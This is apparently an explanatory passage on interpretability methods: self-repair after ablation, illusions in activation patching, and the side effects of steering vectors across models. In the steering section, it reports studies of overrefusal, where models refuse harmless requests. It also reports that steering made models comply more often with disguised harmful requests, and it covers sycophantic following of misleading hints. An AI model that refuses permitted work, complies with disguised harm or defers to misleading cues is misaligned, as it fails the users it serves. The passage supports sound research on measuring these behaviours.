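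Self-repair can also come from reduced erasure. Erasure is when a component lowers a score that an earlier component has raised. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measured each later head's contribution before and after ablating three name movers. Two "negative" heads accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair. These heads normally lower the score of a token that earlier heads already favour, and with the name movers gone they had less to lower.

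Backup and erasure can produce the same measured loss even though the channel's role is quite different in each case. The table shows how much a channel and one later component together contribute to the correct token's score.

| | If the later component erases | If the later component is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6 | 2.0 + 0 = 2.0 |
| Channel deleted | 0 | 1.4 |
| Later component deleted | 2.0 | 2.0 |
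| Both deleted | 0 | 0 |

Deleting the channel lowers the score by 0.6 in both columns. If a later component erases part of the channel's contribution, 0.6 is a fair measure of what the channel adds to the finished prediction, because the rest never reached it. If the later component is a backup, the channel was contributing the full 2.0, and the backup replaced 1.4 of it after the deletion. Deleting only the later component distinguishes the two cases, because the score rises by 1.4 if that component was erasing and stays the same if it was an idle backup.

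### How much later layers restore

In *The Hydra Effect*, a team at Google DeepMind looked for self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. For each of 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played, they replaced the output of one whole layer at a time with its output on 15 other prompts. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer, and several later MLPs that had been lowering the answer's score lowered it less. For attention layers in the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. The MLPs accounted for more of the response when the ablated layer was deeper.

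The Chinchilla model compensates even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The earlier theory that models learn to compensate because of dropout therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

Rushing and Nanda narrowed the ablation to single heads and used a wider range of text. They resample-ablated each head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens from the model's training data, and ran similar tests on other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama. For each head, they focused on the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but on average it was incomplete.

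The amount restored also varied widely from token to token. For the same head, later components sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes restored more than the head had contributed, so ablating the head improved the prediction. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect barely predicted the total effect. So an experimenter can't correct a measured loss by assuming that later layers always restore 70 per cent.

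Nobody knows why models have self-repair, since ablations don't occur in normal use. Rushing and Nanda favour the idea that each layer receives a draft of the prediction and adjusts it to reduce the remaining error. If one head leaves a job undone, a later head that can do the same job will then do it. They support this idea with a head in GPT-2 medium whose direct effect shrank when they added its own output to its input, as if the job were already done. But they also observed informally that induction heads don't seem to be repaired. If the idea is right, self-repair should be strongest for jobs that many heads can do.

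### Self-repair without any repairing component

Some self-repair comes from the final normalisation step, which enlarges whatever remains when an ablation shortens the stream vector. If the divisor changes from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$, and no other component responds, Rushing and Nanda show that the score changes by

$$
\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\Big)\times\text{original score}\;+\;\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\times\text{direct effect}.
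$$

Scores here are relative to the average over all tokens. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, the direct effect of an ablation is −0.5, and the ratio of the old divisor to the new one is 1.02. The score then changes by $0.30-0.51=-0.21$, so a 2 per cent change in length cancels more than half of the direct effect.

Among the tokens where one head of Pythia-160M mattered most, the ratio was above one for 91 per cent with resample ablation, 99 per cent with mean ablation and 100 per cent with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head, in the last layer, sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been adding to it. In Pythia, no head or MLP comes after the last attention layer, so the normalisation must have caused the rise.

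Across many layers and models, the normalisation step compensated for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. This figure is rough because Rushing and Nanda set negative percentages to 0 and those above 100 to 100 before averaging. Random variation around zero would therefore also have produced a positive average.

Measuring the gap between two tokens' scores avoids much of the problem. In the example, suppose a rival token has a score of 13 and the head does not affect it directly. The gap shrinks from 2 to $1.02\times 2-0.51=1.53$, a change of −0.47, which is close to the direct effect of −0.5. The normalisation step enlarges both scores, so most of the enlargement cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

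MLPs also contribute to self-repair, often through a few units. In Llama-7B, one of the 11,008 units in the last MLP made up for at least 10 per cent of a head's direct effect on more than 40 per cent of the tokens tested. But the units change with the text, so an experimenter could not switch off self-repair by freezing the same few every time. In Pythia-160M, no unit was among the ten that contributed most to repair on more than 16 per cent of the tokens where repair was greatest.

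### Correction in newer models

More recent evidence suggests that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other even without an intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers write to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tended to write in a direction partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern, so the self-repair in GPT-2 must have other causes. Tests on GPT-2 may therefore miss a form of compensation that is common in newer models.

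Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the second layer was responding to the first by scaling the first layer's contribution between zero and twice its normal size. The second layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion to the contribution. When they removed the contribution completely, some layers, mostly early ones, wrote in the direction of the missing vector and partly restored it. Patrawala and colleagues caution that this restoration may be unrelated to the normal correction and that such extreme changes put the model in unnatural states.

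They also measured which directions a layer corrects. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives a layer's response to a small change in its input at one token. A change of size $c$ along a unit vector $w$ then has the size

$$
c\,(1+w^\top J\,w)
$$

along $w$ after the layer has added its output. For the strongest directions in the previous layer's contribution, the values of $w^\top Jw$ clustered around −1, which means complete cancellation, and around 0.5, which means that the change grows by half. In pairs of layers without the correction pattern, they clustered around zero.

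These experiments concerned whole layers, but the formula also applies to a single channel. Setting $w=o_j$ would predict how much of a small change in OV channel $j$ remains along its original direction after the next layer. Even if none remains, the layer may not have erased the change, because $J o_j$ can have components in other directions.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that correction could explain why steering often needs a very large vector, since it starts to weaken once a contribution exceeds about twice its normal size. They did not test this on steering vectors. If they are right, a channel might appear to do nothing at low steering strengths and then have a sudden effect at higher ones.

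### Effects that do not add up

Self-repair is one case of a more general problem. The effect of deleting a component depends on what else is present, and this can happen inside a single head. Suppose two QK channels each add 3 points to one token's score, and the only other token has a score of zero.

| Channels deleted | Score of the first token | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 0.998 |
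| Either one | 3 | 0.953 |
| Both | 0 | 0.500 |

Deleting either channel lowers the attention by less than 0.05, and deleting both lowers it by 0.5. Someone who ran only the single ablations could conclude that neither channel matters much, although together they provide all of the head's preference for that token. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes the same problem for redundant heads and concludes that importance is not a property of one component on its own.

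If two components are successive steps in one computation, adding the effects of ablating each one separately overstates their combined effect. Ablating either step loses the whole result, so the sum is twice the loss from ablating both.

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, studied how such dependence affects entire heads in four Llama 3 models. They multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, and trained all the gates together on a task while keeping the model's weights fixed. A slight pressure to close the gates shut off heads the task did not need. Nam and colleagues treated a head as helpful if its gate stayed at 0.5 or above, and repeated the training ten times with different random seeds.

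| Task | Helpful in all ten runs, 1B model | Helpful in at least one run, 1B model | Helpful in all ten runs, 8B model | Helpful in at least one run, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.2% | 72.1% | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 3.9% | 56.6% | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | 38.3% | 81.1% | 25.3% | 75.0% |

Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several different sets of heads that can each do the task. Whether a head is needed depends on which set training happened to keep. The figures exaggerate the variation somewhat, because "all ten runs" is a strict standard. A head that helped in 90 per cent of runs would meet it only 35 per cent of the time. Even so, the difference between 1 and 70 per cent on syntax is hard to explain if each head has a fixed importance.

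They also trained gates to block one ability and preserve another. In one test, the gates were meant to stop a model from working out a task from examples while still letting it follow written instructions. On a plurals task not used in training, accuracy with examples fell from 98 per cent to zero, as intended, but accuracy with instructions also fell, from 98 to 21 per cent. Instruction-following held up well on three of the six tasks. The two abilities therefore seem to share more heads on some tasks than on others.

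GPT-2 small has 9,216 OV channels and so more than 42 million pairs, which means testing every combination of single channels is not feasible. It is more practical to delete one channel, find the later components whose direct effects change most, and then delete those components together with the channel.

### What stands in for the deleted channel

The choice of replacement can also make an effect look too large. Suppose an OV channel only ever writes one of two values along its output direction, 4 units in English text and 10 in French.

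- Zero ablation sets the amount to 0. Later layers have never met this value, and if they respond badly, the damage will appear as evidence that the channel is important.
- Mean ablation over equal amounts of English and French sets it to 7. This also never occurs, and an MLP unit that switches on above 6 would now treat every text as French.
- Resample ablation sets it to 4 or 10, which are both normal. But on half of all English texts, the channel now indicates French while everything else in the stream indicates English. Each part of the state is familiar, and the combination is not.
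- Optimal ablation sets it to the least damaging constant, which need not be 4 or 10 either.

Optimal ablation can never show more damage than the other methods on the texts used to choose the constant. If $L(x,c)$ is the loss on text $x$ when the channel's amount is replaced with $c$, and resampling draws $c$ independently of $x$, then

$$
\min_c\,\mathbb{E}_x[L(x,c)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_c\,\mathbb{E}_x[L(x,c)],
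$$

and zero and the mean are two of the constants that the minimum already covers. If zero ablation does much more damage than optimal ablation, most of its effect comes from the particular value zero, and little comes from losing what the channel says about the text.

The total effect can be larger than the direct effect for a legitimate reason, because later components may depend on what the channel writes. Carefully chosen replacement texts can help separate this dependence from disruption. To test the festival channel, an experimenter could replace its activity on one festival text with its activity on another. If the label is right, this should change very little, and any change must come from disruption or from information that the label leaves out. Replacing it with activity from a text about invoices should have a much larger effect.

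Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing the normalisation divisor during the ablation or avoiding zero ablation. Freezing the divisor stops it from contributing to self-repair, but the component that reads the result then receives a vector of unusual length. They regard the general problem as fundamental to ablation, because a model is not trained to respond to states that no input can produce.

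### A patch that works through an unused direction

An activation patch can have an effect even when the model never uses the information that the patch was supposed to change. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how. Take a state $(x,0)$ and an output that reads only the second coordinate. The output is always zero, whatever $x$ is. Now patch along $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ from a run with $x=-1$ into a run with $x=+1$. The readings along $v$ are $-1/\sqrt2$ and $1/\sqrt2$, so the patched state is

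$$
(1,0)+\Big(-\frac{1}{\sqrt2}-\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\Big)\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}=(1,0)-(1,1)=(0,-1).
$$

The model does not read $x$ along $v$, but the output's move from 0 to −1 suggests that it does. The first coordinate varies with $x$ but has no influence on the output. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction disconnected. The second coordinate is dormant, meaning that it can influence the output but never varies in normal use. Patching either coordinate alone would leave the output at zero. The patch along $v$ changes the output because it measures a difference in the disconnected coordinate and writes half of it into the dormant one.

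Makelov and colleagues found an example of this in GPT-2 small. On the sentences with two names, heads in layers 7 and 8 send the name movers information about whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers looked for this position information using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patches along it change the output as desired. They searched the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to play almost no part in the task, and the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much of the score gap between the two names each patch removed, and how often the model switched to the wrong name.

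| What the patch replaced | Score gap removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part that the MLP's output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part that it ignores | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly increased the gap, but replacing one direction within it removed almost half of the gap. The trained direction most likely combines a disconnected part with a dormant one. The output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so it discards at least three-quarters of the input dimensions, which leaves many possible disconnected directions. After further checks in the residual stream, where patching the whole vector also worked, Makelov and colleagues concluded that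 the trained direction there does carry the position information.

The same effect may explain why other researchers could alter a fact, such as where the Eiffel Tower is, with a rank-one change to an MLP's weights, even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit, so an edit could also work by activating a dormant direction.

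A channel's own singular vectors are safer to patch than a trained direction, as long as the patch stays inside the head. If an experimenter changes only $v_j^\top h$ in what one head reads as values, any effect comes from a coordinate that the head actually reads. Patching the same direction in the residual stream lacks this guarantee, because another component may read a combination of coordinates that never varies in normal use but changes when the patch changes only $v_j^\top h$.

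Deleting a channel can cause a similar problem when two channels in a head cancel each other. Suppose that whenever a festival is mentioned, one channel adds 2 to the input of a later MLP unit and the other subtracts 2, so the unit normally receives nothing about festivals from the head. Deleting the first channel lowers the unit's input by 2, and the experimenter might conclude that the unit depends on festival information. Deleting the whole head would leave the input unchanged. An effect that appears when one channel is deleted but not when the whole head is deleted, like the contrast between the first two rows of the table, is therefore a warning sign of cancellation. Self-repair after the larger ablation could also produce this pattern.

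### The dispute over the illusion

Makelov and colleagues call these results an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Among other objections, they argue that good explanations can also fail the test in the third row of the table. That test patches only the part of a direction that the next matrix reads, and a large drop in effect is meant to indicate an illusion.

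Wu and colleagues use a toy network from the original paper, with the hidden state $(x,0,x)$ and an output equal to twice the second coordinate plus the third. The output is therefore $x$, carried by the third coordinate. Patching that coordinate from $x=5$ into $x=1$ correctly changes the output from 1 to 5. The component of the direction $(0,0,1)$ that affects the output is $(0,0.4,0.2)$. When they patched with this shorter vector, the output reached only 1.8, so the test would reject the one coordinate that carries the signal.

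However, the calculation depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line that the vector spans, which means rescaling the vector to length one. In this example, rescaling removes the discrepancy, because patching along $(0,2,1)/\sqrt5$ moves the output all the way to 5. Wu and colleagues state instead that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger.

Rescaling does not fix the test in the toy network, because the illusory direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ has the same readable part after rescaling and so also passes. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, while the genuine direction keeps 20 per cent. The toy network has only one output, so the test cannot tell the two directions apart. The MLP in GPT-2 small has 768 outputs, so the toy network is a poor guide to how well the test works there. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction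 between illusory and genuine directions artificial in the toy network, since rotating its hidden coordinates makes the two directions swap roles.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The trained MLP direction switched only 4.2 per cent of answers, which they read as a failure to find anything. They point out that the score gap can halve with almost no change in behaviour, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is possible in principle, but the model in this experiment started with average odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name, and removing 46.7 per cent of the gap would reduce those to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that a shift of this size matters because several components usually contribute to the same task, and three such shifts together would change the answer.

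Wu and colleagues object that each direction in the experiments with facts was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. Such a direction may only force one particular answer. This is a fair criticism of the direction as an explanation, but it also supports the original warning that a successful patch does not show where a model stores a fact.

The two groups largely agree on the results but disagree about what they mean. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they switched about 70 per cent of answers with a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 per cent with one in the MLP, much like the original results. They also accept that directions like the MLP one are probably common. Wu and colleagues regard such a direction as a fact about the network's causal structure, and think normal activations will often vary along directions that the next matrix ignores. Makelov and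 colleagues think an explanation has to identify the route that the model itself uses, and they find it implausible that every MLP between two communicating heads is such a route.

For a claim such as "the model uses this channel to link pumpkins to Halloween", the stricter requirement seems right, because the claim is about what happens on ordinary text. For steering, a dormant direction may be useful if it produces the wanted behaviour. But the model's activity never moves along that direction on ordinary text, so observing it on such text cannot show what else the direction will change.

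## Measuring changes in behaviour outside the target

To find an intervention's side effects, an experimenter has to run the edited model on tasks that the edit was not supposed to affect. In 2024, *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* reported that steering vectors tended to make models worse, often by a wide margin, and that many papers either did not measure the loss or measured it in ways that understated it. An edit could change almost anything, so the experimenter also has to decide which behaviours to test and how small a change the tests need to detect.

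### Which behaviours to test

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, call an intervention specific if it changes only its target, and they distinguish three kinds of specificity.

| Kind of specificity | What should stay the same | A possible test for the festival channel |
|---|---|---|
| General | Fluent writing and unrelated abilities | Loss on ordinary text, school maths |
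| Control | Behaviour closely related to the target | Whether "election" still attends to "November" |
| Robustness | The same related behaviour in unusual conditions | The same link in French, or across 2,000 tokens |

("Control" here means a related behaviour that ought to stay the same, not a comparison such as a random direction.)

They applied this scheme to overrefusal, a model's tendency to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They tried five steering methods on four models of up to 8 billion parameters, intervening on a layer's whole activation rather than on channels. On harmless requests like those used to build the steering vectors, every method raised the models' acceptance rates, by 4 to 32 percentage points. On a second, harder set, four of the methods again raised acceptance for all four models, but the fifth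 lowered it by 21 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 2 points for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The only significant loss of general ability found was also with the fifth method, which reduced Qwen's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 62 to 33 per cent and made its text much less fluent. Qwen's safety score on harmful requests rose slightly, perhaps because a model that writes worse text also writes less usable harmful text. A good score on a related behaviour therefore means little unless the model has also kept its general ability.

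In all four models, steering mostly preserved refusals of plainly harmful requests but made the models more likely to comply when the same requests were disguised. Goyal and Daumé had chosen each steering strength to maximise the difference between how the model treated harmless and harmful requests on validation prompts. This protects the related behaviour, refusing harmful requests, on similar prompts but evidently not on others. Of the 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks they reviewed, eight included tests of general ability, two included tests of a related behaviour, and none included tests of whether the related behaviour was robust.

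For a single QK channel, the experimenter can also use the model to choose what to test. The softmax formula gives the exact change in the head's attention on any text, so the experimenter can rank a large sample of texts by the size of that change and read the top ones. Any that have nothing to do with festivals would show where the label is incomplete, and are good places to look for side effects.

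### A matrix of side effects

*SteeringControl* (2025) introduced a benchmark that steers one behaviour at a time and also tests others. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, did this on a larger scale, with 67 behaviours such as giving examples, asking clarifying questions, showing empathy and spotting harmful intent. They steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B by adding a vector to the whole residual stream at one middle layer, for every token, so their results do not measure the effects of steering single heads or channels.

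For each behaviour, they computed a steering vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. They kept a vector only if it reliably changed the target behaviour in the intended direction. They then found the widest range of strengths, positive and negative, at which the model's text stayed coherent.

The model answered each of 96 prompts four times at each of five evenly spaced strengths in that range. The prompts came in six sets of 16: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing, and borderline-harmful requests. The variety matters because a behaviour can change only on prompts where it could appear. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer for all 67 behaviours, nearly all on a scale from 1 to 4.

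For steered behaviour $i$, measured behaviour $j$ and prompt $p$, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the 20 scores. They averaged the slopes over the $P=96$ prompts and multiplied by the width $w_i$ of the range of strengths:

$$
\hat\beta_{ijp}=\frac{\sum(\alpha-\bar\alpha)\,s_{jp}}{\sum(\alpha-\bar\alpha)^2},\qquad
M_{ij}=\frac1P\sum_p\hat\beta_{ijp},\qquad
\Delta_{ij}=w_iM_{ij}.
$$

Here $\alpha$ is the steering strength, $\bar\alpha$ is its average, and $s_{jp}$ is the score. If the strength runs from −0.02 to 0.02 and the average slope is 5, then $\Delta_{ij}=0.04\times5=0.2$, so the score rises by 0.2 points across the range. The numbers $M_{ij}$ form the cross-effect matrix. Each entry was tested for a difference from zero by comparing it with the variation in slope between prompts, with a correction for the number of tests.

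| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours steered successfully | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median size of a significant side effect | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Smallest change the design could typically detect | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Pairs that affect each other in opposite directions | 39 | 95 | 53 |

Each steering vector changed between 22 and 33 other behaviours on average. A change of 0.2 points is modest, equivalent to one in five answers moving up a level. But on the two larger models, the largest 10% of significant effects exceeded 0.75 points. The number of behaviours affected also varied greatly between vectors. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering towards spotting harmful intent affected nine.

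Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This suggests the side effects come from the particular directions rather than from disturbing the model in general, though the check covered only six entries of the matrix and one random seed.

The side effects are also far from independent. A single pattern accounts for about 64 per cent of the variation in each matrix. It runs from elaborate answers, with more initiative, examples and step-by-step explanation, to short, minimal ones. Answer length explains at most 19 per cent of the measured effects, so the pattern also involves content. Each matrix has about five effective dimensions by the measure Ong and colleagues use, compared with 23 to 26 after random shuffling. Twenty side effects from one vector may therefore be a few changes counted under many names. But removing the main pattern left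 roughly half of the significant effects mostly intact, so a test of verbosity alone would miss many side effects.

All these figures depend on a language model's scoring of the answers. A second judge from another model family ranked the answers it re-scored in almost the same order (correlation 0.93). But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, agreement reached the team's own threshold on only four. The matrix is good evidence that steering changes the text in consistent ways, but it is less certain that each column measures the behaviour in its heading.

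### Similarity between directions

Running the model 128,000 times takes a lot of compute, so researchers often compare directions instead. They take a low cosine similarity between a steering vector and the direction for another behaviour as a sign that steering won't change that behaviour. Ong and colleagues found that low similarity is a poor predictor of this.

Side effects are not symmetric. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs in which both effects were significant, 18 to 26 per cent had opposite signs. The signs nearly always stayed the same when Ong and colleagues split the prompts into random halves. The cosine similarity between two steering directions is the same in either order, so it must mispredict at least one effect in every such pair.

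They also used the similarities to predict side effects on behaviours left out of the fit. Plain cosine similarity explained 6 per cent of the variation in Gemma-3-4B, 1 per cent in Gemma-3-12B and 19 per cent in Qwen. The best of several refined versions explained at most 23 per cent, and the best version differed between models. In a smaller experiment that steered each behaviour at its own layer, similarity explained none of the variation.

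A vector's similarity to the refusal direction also failed to predict how the vector would change refusals. Similarly, a large overlap between a channel's output direction $o_j$ and the direction for a sensitive behaviour is a reason to test that behaviour, but the test is still needed when the overlap is small.

### Forecasts from ordinary text

Ong and colleagues then tried to forecast the matrix without steering at all. From 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers per model, they fitted two things. A matrix $W$ predicts the activation four or five layers after the steered layer from the activation at the steered layer. A vector $r_j$ predicts the judge's score for behaviour $j$ from that later activation. The forecast for steering along $v_i$ is

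$$
\hat M_{ij}=r_j^\top W\,v_i .
$$

The forecast uses one vector to steer behaviour $i$ and another to detect behaviour $j$, much as the two-feature example needed one vector to write $x_1$ and another to read it. The forecast for steering $i$ and measuring $j$ can therefore differ from the forecast for steering $j$ and measuring $i$.

The forecasts were useful but rough. For steering vectors not used in the fitting, the rank correlation between forecast and measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Measurement noise would limit even a perfect forecast to a correlation of 0.83 to 0.91. These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that a probe could detect reliably.

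For the 10 per cent of pairs with the largest forecast effects, the forecast got the sign right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. However, cosine similarity got 66 to 75 per cent of the signs right in the pairs it ranked highest, and the difference between the two methods was within the range of chance. The main drawback of cosine similarity here is that, unlike the forecast, it needs a working steering vector for every behaviour.

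The forecasts were worse at finding the largest side effects. Of the five behaviours that the forecast ranked highest for a vector, an average of one to two were in the most strongly affected tenth. A list of the behaviours that had changed most under other vectors did better, with two to three. Where a measured matrix already existed, copying the side effects of the most similar vector also gave a higher rank correlation, of 0.47 to 0.52. Some behaviours seem to change under almost any steering, so previous measurements on the same model are worth keeping.

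In principle, the same formula could use an OV channel's output direction $o_j$ in place of $v_i$, with the sign set by what the channel usually writes. It is an open question whether the formula would predict the effects of such a small edit.

### What is known about single heads

No comparable matrix appears to exist for single heads or channels. Generating enough answers to build one would be feasible, at least for one head. With 20 answers to each of 96 prompts for each channel, a matrix for the festival head's 64 OV channels would take about 123,000 answers, slightly fewer than Ong and colleagues generated for each model.

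The closest evidence comes from experiments that ablated heads chosen for their importance to one task and tested the model on another. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating five heads greatly reduced a chosen ability, such as maths, coding or rhyming, and left general language ability largely intact. Heads chosen using GSM8K's word problems also mattered for plain arithmetic, and heads chosen using arithmetic also mattered for word problems. Impairing arithmetic along with word problems would count as a success if the target was mathematics in general, but as a side effect if the target was only word problems.

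Other results show that tasks share heads to a greater extent. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) found one head in Gemma 4 31B whose ablation damaged both copying and binary addition more than ablating any other head tested. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026) reported that ablating the quarter of a video model's heads that mattered most for recognising actions also substantially reduced accuracy on other tasks.

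*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that the effect of ablation on other datasets can depend on the model. The researchers used one dataset, SST-2, to identify attention heads that help a model recognise which task a set of examples illustrates. In three Llama models, ablating these heads reduced accuracy to near zero on three other datasets and lowered it less on two more. Accuracy fell less in Qwen models, and in Yi-34B a different dataset was among the worst affected.

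Even a comparison of two tasks can leave it uncertain whether an ablation specifically affects the target task. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) ablated the five heads, out of 144, that mattered most for copying. This raised the loss on copying by 0.139 nats more than the loss on arithmetic. With random sets of heads, the average difference was 0.011 nats, but about one set in twenty exceeded 0.163. The paper estimates a 7.8 per cent probability of a difference this large arising by chance, and acknowledges that part of the effect may be general disruption.

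Two tasks that share a head could still use different channels of it, as finding places and matching festivals seem to do in the festival head. Repeating these experiments with one channel deleted at a time would show how often that happens.

### When an average hides the damage

A single score can hide a side effect that the tests detected. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) scales each of eleven measures of side effects to its own range and averages the results. An average loss of 0.09 could mean that every measure fell by 9 per cent of its range, or that ten stayed the same and one fell by its full range. The paper found that steering methods ranked differently from measure to measure, and it recommends looking at each measure separately.

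Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steered models away from social stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended, in models that had only been pretrained, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, a difference that was not visible in the overall scores.

A score that rewards several things at once can rise even as an unwanted behaviour becomes more common. Suppose a model gives 40 stereotyped, 40 unbiased and 20 irrelevant answers to 100 questions, and the score gives one point for each unbiased answer and half a point for each stereotyped one, since it is at least relevant. If steering turns the 20 irrelevant answers into 10 stereotyped and 10 unbiased ones, the score rises from 60 to 75, although the model now gives more stereotyped answers. Reporting how often each kind of answer changed into each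 other kind would make this obvious.

Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning concentrates a model's activations in fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap more. Whether or not this is correct, an experimenter who tests an intervention on a pretrained model should repeat the off-target tests on the fine-tuned version before using the intervention there.

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four ways of reducing bias, including activation patching, on ten models and warns that reducing one bias can make others worse. Someone who reduces gender bias and measures only gender bias would miss any rise in religious bias.

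### Differences between models

A clean result on one model may not hold on another. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods in *Steering off Course*, on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. One of the methods, function vectors, is relevant to attention channels because it builds its steering vector from attention heads. It averages the output of each of a few influential heads over examples of a task, sums these averages, and adds the result to the residual stream so that the model does the task without examples.

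The test tasks included antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. Da Silva and colleagues compared the accuracy achieved with function vectors to each model's accuracy when given five examples. With default settings, function vectors reached at least 90 per cent of the five-example accuracy in only 20 per cent of the combinations of model and task. After a search for the best layer, strength and number of heads, they reached that level in 52 per cent. The number of heads needed also varied. In one Mistral model, the vector for naming capitals became effective only when it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total.

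These experiments measured whether steering worked, but not what else it changed. Side effects probably vary between models too, since they depend on the same weights as the intended effect. In the matrices from Ong and colleagues, the tendency towards longer or shorter answers recurred in all three models, but the behaviours with the most side effects were not the same in all three. An off-target test of the festival channel in Llama 3.2-1B would therefore be weak evidence about a similar-looking channel in another model.

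### Side effects that nobody listed

Any fixed set of tests will miss changes that its designers did not think of. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) search for these changes. They group prompts by subject, collect answers from the original and edited models, and show about 20 pairs of answers to a language model, which proposes a difference in plain words.

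A proposed difference is weak evidence on its own, because a language model will find a difference between almost any two sets of text. Pope and colleagues therefore test each proposed difference on prompts that weren't used to generate it. A second language model reads the proposed difference and one answer at a time, without being told which model wrote the answer, and scores how well the answer fits each side of the difference. They accept the difference only if these scores reliably separate the two models after a correction for the number of proposals.

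To check the method, they gave a model a hidden instruction to adopt one of 36 personas and searched for the change using prompts about other subjects. In every run, at least one group of prompts led to a description of the right persona, and on average 65 per cent of the groups did. They also applied the method to three real interventions. For a model retrained on another model's reasoning, about 108 of 135 proposed differences passed the test on one collection of prompts. About 41 passed for a model with edited facts, which is a much narrower change, and those differences were harder to detect.

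Pope and colleagues did not test steering or ablation, but their method needs only text from the two models, so it should work when one of them has a channel deleted. It may detect no change if the edit is small and few prompts activate the channel, so choosing prompts that activate it would help.

### Testing several strengths

Side effects depend on the strength of the intervention. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, they generally grew with the target effect, though weak steering sometimes improved off-target scores. The same vector could therefore look harmful, harmless or helpful depending on the strength tested. Two methods are comparable only at strengths where they change the target equally. In that paper, no activation-steering method was better than prompting when the comparison included both the target effect and the side effects.

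*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports tests of a steering vector meant to stop models from following misleading hints. The vector was tried at several strengths, and one was chosen for each model. At that strength, steering corrected 7 to 20 per cent of the errors caused by the hints and preserved at least 90 per cent of the correct answers. Whether this improves accuracy overall depends on how many answers of each kind the model gives without steering. If it gives 700 correct answers and makes 100 errors because of the hints, steering would correct 7 to 20 errors but could spoil up to 70 correct answers.

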